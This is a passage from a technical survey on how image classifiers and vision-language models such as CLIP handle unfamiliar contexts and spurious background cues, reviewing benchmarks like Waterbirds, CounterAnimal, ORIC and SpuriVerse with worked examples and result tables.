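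Zhou and colleagues also prove that, even with enough data for an exhaustive search to find the useful feature, there are cases where no fast algorithm can. The proof depends on an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem, and it covers the worst case, not typical photographs. In a small simulation with 20 features, four of them useful, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Exhaustive search had only 4,845 sets of four to try there, but the number becomes unmanageable for the thousands of features in an image network.

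Their tests on Waterbirds fit the advice about data. When the training sources shared a strong link between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 68% for ERM, 74% for IRM and 79% for GroupDRO. Without that link, it was 84%, 86% and 87%. Changing the data therefore raised ERM's accuracy by 16 points, compared with the 11 points gained by switching from ERM to GroupDRO on the original data. But the second setting removes the shared link, so the gain may come from weaker bias as much as from greater variety. IRM requires a record of which source each image came from, and GroupDRO requires group labels. The results are averages over five runs, but the search for good settings may have been less thorough for ERM than for the other two methods, so the gaps between methods are less certain than the gains from changing the data.

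### Choosing which photographs to add

If changing the data helps so much, the obvious target is an equal number of images in every group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, show that other mixes can do as well. They represent an image by an object feature and a context feature, with separabilities m₁ and m₂ that measure how easily each can be read. A classifier gives the context a weight of τ relative to the object. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is

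Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the sign is plus when the context matches the class and minus when it does not. The table uses m₁ = m₂ = 2, the values in the researchers' main example.

| Weight on context, τ | Matching groups | Mismatched groups | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.1 | 93.9% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
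| 0.5 | 97.1% | 73.6% | 85.4% |

A balanced training set leads to τ = 0. So does the second training set in the table of shift types, where 90% of the dogs and 90% of the cats are outdoors, because the setting does not help to tell them apart. That kind of imbalance would do no harm in this model with unlimited data, but it might do harm if the training set had only 50 dogs indoors, since a real network also has to learn what dogs look like in indoor light.

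Pan and colleagues computed average accuracy for a fine grid of mixes and found that the top tenth all scored at least 91.8%, within 0.3 points of the balanced mix. But a small drop in the average can hide a larger drop in some groups. In the second row of the table, the average falls by only 0.3 points, while accuracy on the mismatched groups falls by 2.4. In experiments with 343 mixes on each of four datasets, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, many unbalanced mixes also matched the balanced one on average accuracy.

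The practical proposal is to calculate which change in the training mix would raise average accuracy fastest, and to collect images accordingly. From three uneven starting mixes, this improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance. The researchers chose those three because their theory predicted a large difference, so the usual advantage is probably smaller. In one test on Waterbirds, they repeated images of rare groups until the training set reached a target mix. Worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with a balanced target and 54.1% with the calculated one. The results for a test that instead removed images of common groups contain an error, because the balanced target's reported average over groups (77.7%) is lower than its worst-group accuracy (83.7%).

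This approach needs group labels and an estimate of how easily a network can recognize the object and the context. The main comparisons use ordinary training throughout and change only the data, which avoids comparing a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

### Training with object masks

Methods that compare groups fail if the training set contains no exceptions to learn from. A mask that marks the object's outline provides another kind of information. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) uses masks to change the loss directly.

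In many convolutional networks, each class score is a sum of contributions from a grid of image locations. For the correct class t and another class k, let C be the amount by which a location favours t over k. Ordinary cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum over all classes,

log Σ_k exp(−ΣC)

where the inner sum runs over all locations. The new loss keeps −C for locations on the object but replaces it with +|C| for locations in the context. A contribution from the context now raises the loss whether it helps or hurts.

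Suppose there are two classes and the object favours the correct one by 2. If the context adds another 1, ordinary loss falls from log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13 to log(1 + e⁻³) = 0.05, which encourages the network to use the context. The new loss rises to log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31, and is lowest when the context contributes nothing.

The strictest test was a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears against a matching background. The table shows results for ResNet-50s with a 14 × 14 grid of locations.

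| Training | Waterbirds, usual / swapped backgrounds | ImageNet / replaced backgrounds | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 98.5% / 38.4% | 82.3% / 74.7% | 79.8% |
| Context blanked out in training | 92.3% / 64.4% | 80.7% / 75.5% | 80.8% |
| Causal feature alignment | 93.1% / 77.5% | 79.5% / 73.5% | 75.9% |
| New loss | 94.4% / 79.1% | 81.3% / 76.8% | 88.7% |

The new loss doubled accuracy on swapped Waterbirds backgrounds, but accuracy there is still 15 points lower than on the usual backgrounds. One reason may be that each location in the last layers draws on a wide area of the image, so locations on the bird can still carry information about the water around it. On ImageNet, the loss raised accuracy by 2.1 points on a 2025 set with manually replaced backgrounds and lowered it by 1.1 points on ordinary photographs, where the context is often useful evidence.

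All the methods that use masks received the same ones, and networks need them only during training. Setpal and Liu used existing masks for Waterbirds and generated the others with segmentation models. In a second set of ImageNet results, with a coarser 7 × 7 grid, the ERM network was a downloaded model with no further training, while the researchers trained the other methods' networks further. The 14 × 14 comparison in the table is fairer because they trained the ERM network too. The loss is hard to apply to vision transformers because they mix information from all parts of an image, which makes it difficult to assign a contribution to a single location.

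## Context shift in models trained on web-scale data

Most of the networks compared so far were trained on ImageNet or a smaller collection of labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million web images with their captions. It can classify images without further training, and its scores on distribution-shift benchmarks led many researchers to look for the source of robustness in the training data rather than the training method.

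### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. In each training step, the networks process a batch of N images and their N captions. Write s(i,j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, measured as the cosine of the angle between their lists. With τ as a constant that sets the scale, the loss for image i is

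−ln [exp(s(i,i)/τ) / (exp(s(i,1)/τ) + … + exp(s(i,N)/τ))]

The loss falls as the image moves closer to its own caption and away from the others. A second term does the same for each caption.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification. If a picture has a similarity of 0.26 to the dog caption and 0.24 to the cat caption, and the temperature τ is 0.01, the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Small differences in similarity can therefore produce large differences in probability, and the wording of the captions can change the scores.

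Janouskova and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP2, a later relative of CLIP trained on web-scale data, with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with SigLIP2 at 82.1% and the ConvNeXt at 82.4%. On ObjectNet, where a program chose the room and the object's rotation, they scored 60.7% and 25.7%. On the paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, they scored 85.6% and 33.9%. SigLIP2 is also a much larger network, so its training data may not explain the whole difference.

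Taori and colleagues had found that extra training data sometimes gave effective robustness. In 2022 Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the mix of images it was trained on, and found that the number of images, the captions and the loss mattered little. They did not identify which property of the mix was responsible. A varied collection might teach a network features that work in any context, or it might contain images like those in the test sets.

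### Photographs and renditions

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation by retraining models without the images that closely resembled test images. The retrained models lost little accuracy. But removing near-copies of the test sketches still leaves millions of other sketches in the training set.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all renditions, such as sketches and paintings, from LAION-200M, a web collection of about 200 million captioned images without near-duplicates. They first labelled 19,000 of the images by hand. They counted images with fine texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures such as collages as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labelled images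 to sort the rest, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to each type were assigned correctly.

This strict threshold excluded almost two thirds of the collection, leaving 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the training set from the 2023 paper.

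The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
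| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on the random sample. The relative drop in accuracy was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to persist at larger scales. Natural images still helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

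Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain generalisation remains unsolved even with very large training sets. Their evidence is strong for changes of style. Any renditions the filter missed would have raised the natural-only model's score, so the true drop in score could be slightly larger.

The study provides less evidence about context. On the natural test sets as a group, which included ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as one trained on LAION-200M. Renditions therefore don't explain CLIP's advantage on photographs. But the 57 million natural images show objects in a wide variety of settings, so the experiment does not test a model on settings it has never seen. A comparable test of context would have to remove, for example, every cow on a beach from the training data while keeping other cows and other beaches.

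### What counts as an unseen context

Researchers using NICO++ can leave all winter photographs out of the training set. Nobody can easily do this for a model trained on billions of images, and many companies do not disclose their training data. LAION-C describes the same problem for blur and noise, which are common in web images.

For web-scale models, it makes more sense to ask how rare a combination is. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, use pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an object x and a setting z appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

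PMI(x, z) = ln [p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z))]

Suppose a collection has 2 billion images, of which one in 1,000 shows a cow and one in 50 shows a beach. If cows and beaches appeared independently, 40,000 images would show both. If only 4,000 do, the PMI is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. A collection of a million images with the same proportions would have only two images of cows on beaches. The larger collection gives a model thousands of examples, but a beach is still evidence against a cow.

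In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a related idea to build a test without access to the training data. They call an object out of distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture, or if its form is unusual. To find such objects, they use models trained like CLIP to score how well each object's name matches the picture. In theory, the best possible score rises with the PMI between the picture and the name. They select objects with an unusually low score or rank as candidates, and people check the results.

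OODBench has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. About 18,000 are "hard", because several scoring models flagged them, and 22,000 are "simple", because the scoring models disagreed about them. Lin and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, and found that they did notably worse on these items even when the categories were common. Further questions test counting and reasoning.

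However, a low score can have other causes. A small cup at the edge of a kitchen photograph may match the picture poorly even though cups are common in kitchens. OODBench reports that its items overlap very little with the training data of open models, and that accuracy drops in both open and closed models. But accuracy would also drop if the objects were just hard to see. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models overlook minor or unusual objects than that they fail in unfamiliar contexts.

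*What Remains OOD?* (October 2026) criticises OODBench for keeping the categories fixed. It instead tests which of 560 concepts each of 37 models and variants can recognise, using a separate threshold for each model, and finds widespread difficulties. This test is further removed from context shift than OODBench, since a model may fail on an unfamiliar concept in any setting.

### UrbanCars

Tests that change an object's surroundings directly do not require knowledge of a model's training data. UrbanCars, a 2023 dataset of composite images, tests whether a model can distinguish city cars from country cars. Each image combines a car with a background and a second object, either of which can be typical of the wrong class.

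In 2025, Peng and colleagues tested a medium-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on UrbanCars without further training. It scored 82.0% when the background and second object both matched the car, 70.0% when the second object was misleading, and 37.2% when the background was misleading. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so CLIP's answers matched a misleading background more often than the car.

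To explain such errors, the researchers divide CLIP's similarity score into parts from the object, the context and their combination. Suppose a photo shows a dog in a living room. The dog adds 0.20 to the score for the caption "dog" and 0.17 to the score for "cat", while the room adds 0.05 and 0.09. If the combination adds nothing, "cat" scores higher, at 0.26 to 0.25. Subtracting half of the room's part corrects the error, because "dog" then scores 0.225 and "cat" 0.215.

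The researchers estimate the context's contribution from the image patches that match none of the classes. Their method subtracts part of that contribution and averages over other backgrounds. The best version raised accuracy with misleading backgrounds from 37.2% to 48.0%, which is still no better than guessing. It raised accuracy with matching cues from 82.0% to 89.6%.

Other published results for CLIP are much higher. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report a worst-group accuracy of 87.2% on UrbanCars for a larger version, ViT-L/14. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because worst-group results for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds also differ. Peng and colleagues report 52.5%, while Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6%. Differences in class captions may explain part of the gap. A single zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence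 of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

### CounterAnimal

Composites like those in UrbanCars can also look unnatural. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses unedited photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. Its dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 of ImageNet's animal classes. The "common" group shows each animal against a usual background, such as snow for polar bears, and the "counter" group shows it against a less usual one, such as dirt.

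Wang and colleagues note that earlier tests had mostly targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They chose CounterAnimal's backgrounds to expose the weaknesses of CLIP, and CLIP models of different sizes and with different training data all did worse on the counter group. ImageNet models were less affected, which may partly reflect how the backgrounds were chosen. They also argue from theory that CLIP's objective gives no extra protection against misleading cues, though larger models and better training data did help.

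Results from 2025 show a smaller difference between the two types of model. The first two rows of the table are from Rubinstein and colleagues, and the last two are from Janouskova and colleagues. AlphaCLIP is a version of CLIP that also takes a mask marking the object as input.

| Model | Common | Counter | Gap in points | Gap with the animal isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | n/a | n/a | 15.0 | 8.5 |
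| AlphaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.0% | 62.0% | 17.0 | 15.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 92.0% | 82.4% | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet | 87.3% | 71.6% | 15.6 | 11.5 |

ConvNeXt, the ImageNet model, lost more accuracy than SigLIP2 and about as much as AlphaCLIP. On the logit scale, which accounts for differences in starting accuracy, the drops are about 1.0 for ConvNeXt, 0.9 for SigLIP2 and 0.8 for AlphaCLIP. None of the three is clearly more robust.

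The last column suggests that the background is only part of the problem. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced everything except the animal with grey, more than half of CLIP's gap remained. They conclude that the counter photographs are harder for a variety of reasons. The other rows are weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and Janouskova and colleagues' rectangular crops include some of it. Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose which object to keep, but a rule that did not use the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points.

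Two newer designs control backgrounds more closely. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives each of 33 classes the same list of generated backgrounds, which removes one source of difference between groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs to train classifiers on top of web-trained models. In one task, the training photographs might always show one kind of bird against snow and a similar kind against grass, and the test photographs swap the backgrounds.

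The advantage of web-scale training also depends on the type of error. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger versions did better. But it was much worse at handling ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and words in the picture.

### ORIC: unexpected objects and missing ones

Vision-language models can also name objects that are not there. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models make this error and whether they miss unexpected objects, such as a train in an office. It contains 2,000 questions about whether an object is present, based on 1,000 photographs from COCO.

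For the questions with the answer "yes", the researchers divided the objects in each photograph into larger and smaller ones. Given only the names of the larger objects as context, GPT-5 classified each smaller one as expected or unexpected, and the researchers kept the unexpected ones. For the "no" questions, they found a similar photograph and used CLIP to choose absent objects that fitted it well. A manual check of 300 questions found errors in 2%.

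Before building the full test, Li and colleagues ran a small comparison. They took 50 questions from an older benchmark and replaced the object named in each, keeping the photographs the same. For a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?" They scored models by F1, which combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of cases found, and averaged it over "yes" and "no".

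| Model | Original questions | Incongruous questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 |

The researchers attribute the whole drop to context because the photographs are the same, but the objects differ, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller or less visible than a bat. The main test has the same weakness because its "yes" questions are always about the smaller objects in a photograph. A drop of almost 40 points is far too large to be chance, even with 50 questions, but its cause is less certain.

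Scores on the full test were higher. Of the 18 vision-language models tested in 2025, Qwen3-VL-8B had the best F1, at 79.6, and GPT-5 scored 78.6. Two object detectors scored about 72. Llama-3.2-11B scored 33.3, which is what a model gets by answering "no" to every question.

Qwen3-VL answered "yes" 44.9% of the time, although "yes" was correct 50% of the time. This rate and its other scores imply that it missed about 25% of the objects that were present and reported about 15% of those that were absent. Further training on 600 similar examples improved its results on ORIC and two other benchmarks.

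### SpuriVerse

ORIC relies on a definition of what is unexpected, whereas *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from one model's mistakes and looks for their causes. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks incorrectly. It attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining.

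For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the case if accuracy was at least 30 points lower with the cue for at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 original questions and 1,240 generated pictures with the cue. With only ten pictures on each side, the difference between two accuracies of about 70% has a standard error of about 20 points, so some of the 124 cases may have passed by chance.

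The table shows six of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks.

| Model (results from 2025) | Original questions | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
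| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model beat guessing on the original questions, but this is less alarming given that GPT-4o had got all of those questions wrong. GPT-4o would score zero if it always gave the same answers, and models with similar weaknesses are also at a disadvantage. The generated pictures are a fairer test, though their selection also favoured cases in which a model had failed.

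Only some of the misleading cues are backgrounds. In 37% of cases, the cue was the most prominent thing in the picture, and in 33% it was an object that often accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking.

Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, compared with 25.0% when it was asked to reason step by step. The warning lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only about two points.

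Training helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on some of the cases and tested it on cues absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on real examples and to 78.4% after training on generated ones. The test had only about 25 questions, so these figures are rough, but the larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. That gain came with a 14% loss in overall performance, which suggests that the same cues often help with ordinary questions.

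The models in ORIC and SpuriVerse date from 2025 or earlier. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) tested newer combinations of objects and properties that defy common sense. When asked about an object's colour, most models were right only about 30% of the time. An unexpected colour changes the object rather than its surroundings, but the error is similar because the model can answer with what is usual instead of what is in the picture.

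### Linear probes as a baseline

A user with labelled photographs can train a linear probe, which fits only the last layer of a pretrained network, instead of relying on zero-shot predictions. Linear probing outperformed full training on Office-Home and corrected some spurious correlations.

Lyou, Choi and colleagues compared linear probes with specialised methods on 60 categories from NICO++ in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (July 2026). They held out two of the dataset's six contexts at a time, such as outdoor and water, and trained on the other four.

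| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.5% | 90.2% |
| MIRO (limits how far the features move from the pretrained ones) | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| VL2V (learns from CLIP's image and text features) | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| CLIPood (fine-tunes CLIP but stays close to the original) | n/a | 91.5% |
| The researchers' method | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Switching the linear probe from the ResNet-50 to CLIP raised accuracy by 7.7 points. With CLIP, the older specialised methods gained at most 1.6 points over the probe, and MIRO did worse than the probe with both networks. Any new method should therefore at least beat a linear probe on the same pretrained network.

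Zero-shot CLIP is a less reliable baseline. On Terra Incognita's camera-trap photographs, it scored 34.4%, while a linear probe on the same model scored 57.3%, MIRO 54.3% and CLIPood 60.4%. Camera-trap pictures look different from most captioned photographs, so even a little training on similar pictures helps a lot.

The new method's large gains come from fixing a target for each class. With t_k as CLIP's numbers for the caption "a photo of a [class k]" and m_k as the average feature of the training images in that class, its loss is

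cross-entropy against the captions − 0.1 × average cos(t_k, m_k) − average ‖m_k‖

Each image's feature has length one, so the class average m_k has length one only if all the images in the class have the same feature. The average of two features at right angles, for example, has length 0.71. The last term therefore pushes the features of dogs on grass and dogs in snow towards the same point, and the middle term moves that point towards the caption's feature.

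The captions' meaning is not always essential. On Office-Home, random targets reached 76.6% and captions 79.0%, both above the previous best of 74.4%. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, random targets reached only 36.4%, while captions reached 58.3%.

A score of 95.7% for a ResNet-50 is surprisingly high and needs independent replication. In the original NICO++ experiments, an ordinary network trained on the test contexts themselves reached about 86%, although it had to choose among 80 categories. Lyou and colleagues also acknowledge that pretraining may have exposed networks to pictures like those in the tests. They repeated the comparison on other benchmarks with DINOv2, which learned without labels and which they consider less likely to have this problem. Their method kept a clear lead, while most others scored close to the linear probe.

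### Combining the object with its surroundings

Cropping to the object had helped on ObjectNet but hurt on fungi, so Janouskova and colleagues built RCOR, a method that classifies both the whole image and the crops and then chooses between the answers.

A detector proposes several boxes and gives each a score w for how likely it is to contain a complete object. The classifier then labels the crop from each box with confidence p. RCOR selects the crop with the highest product w × p. It uses that crop's label if the product exceeds w₁ × p(whole), where w₁ is the highest box score and p(whole) is the classifier's confidence on the whole image. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image.

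Suppose one box has w = 0.8 and p = 0.6 and another has w = 0.4 and p = 0.9. The products are 0.48 and 0.36, so RCOR selects the first crop. It then compares 0.48 with 0.8 times the confidence on the whole image. If that confidence is 0.7, RCOR selects the whole image, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 is greater than 0.48. If it is 0.5, RCOR selects the crop, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 is less than 0.48.

The table shows the 2025 results without training on crops. Hard ImageNet is a set of classes whose objects are strongly linked to their backgrounds.

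| Test set | ConvNeXt: whole / crop / combined | SigLIP2: whole / crop / combined |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% / 82.2% / 83.4% | 82.1% / 77.2% / 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% / 76.4% / 81.3% | 74.4% / 57.3% / 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, counter group | 71.6% / 77.6% / 77.7% | 82.4% / 83.0% / 84.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% / 39.3% / 37.9% | 60.7% / 59.4% / 64.0% |

Removing the surroundings lowered SigLIP2's score on Hard ImageNet by 17 points, and combining the two predictions recovered almost all of that loss. On ObjectNet, SigLIP2 did better with the combination than with either prediction alone. Some of these gains may come simply from combining two predictions, which often helps even when both use the same information.

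The 17-point loss also overstates the value of context, because a crop can contain the wrong object. When the researchers used the true label to guide the detector on Hard ImageNet, the combined accuracy rose above that for whole images. Rubinstein and colleagues found the same problem on the backgrounds challenge, where CLIP scored 91.9% on whole images, 95.2% on isolated objects selected using the true label, and 88.6% on isolated objects selected by a rule that didn't use the label.

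Combining the predictions can also bring back some reliance on the background. On Spawrious, where dog breeds swap backgrounds between training and testing, a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on whole images scored 37.9%, one fine-tuned on crops scored 94.3%, and the combination scored 83.0%. RCOR relies on confidence when combining predictions, and the whole-image network was probably often confident when it was wrong.

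Even with accurate outlines of the objects, the effect of removing context depends on the model. In 2026, *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* compared models' answers for full scenes with their answers for the same objects on a grey background. Removing the scene raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in naming the object from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL3.5's from 91% to 76%. The test makes context unusually helpful, because the seven wrong options each come from a different type of scene. A model that recognises a kitchen can often rule them out without looking at the object. LLaVA recognised the type of scene 96% of the time, about as often as InternVL, but this did not improve its answers about the objects.
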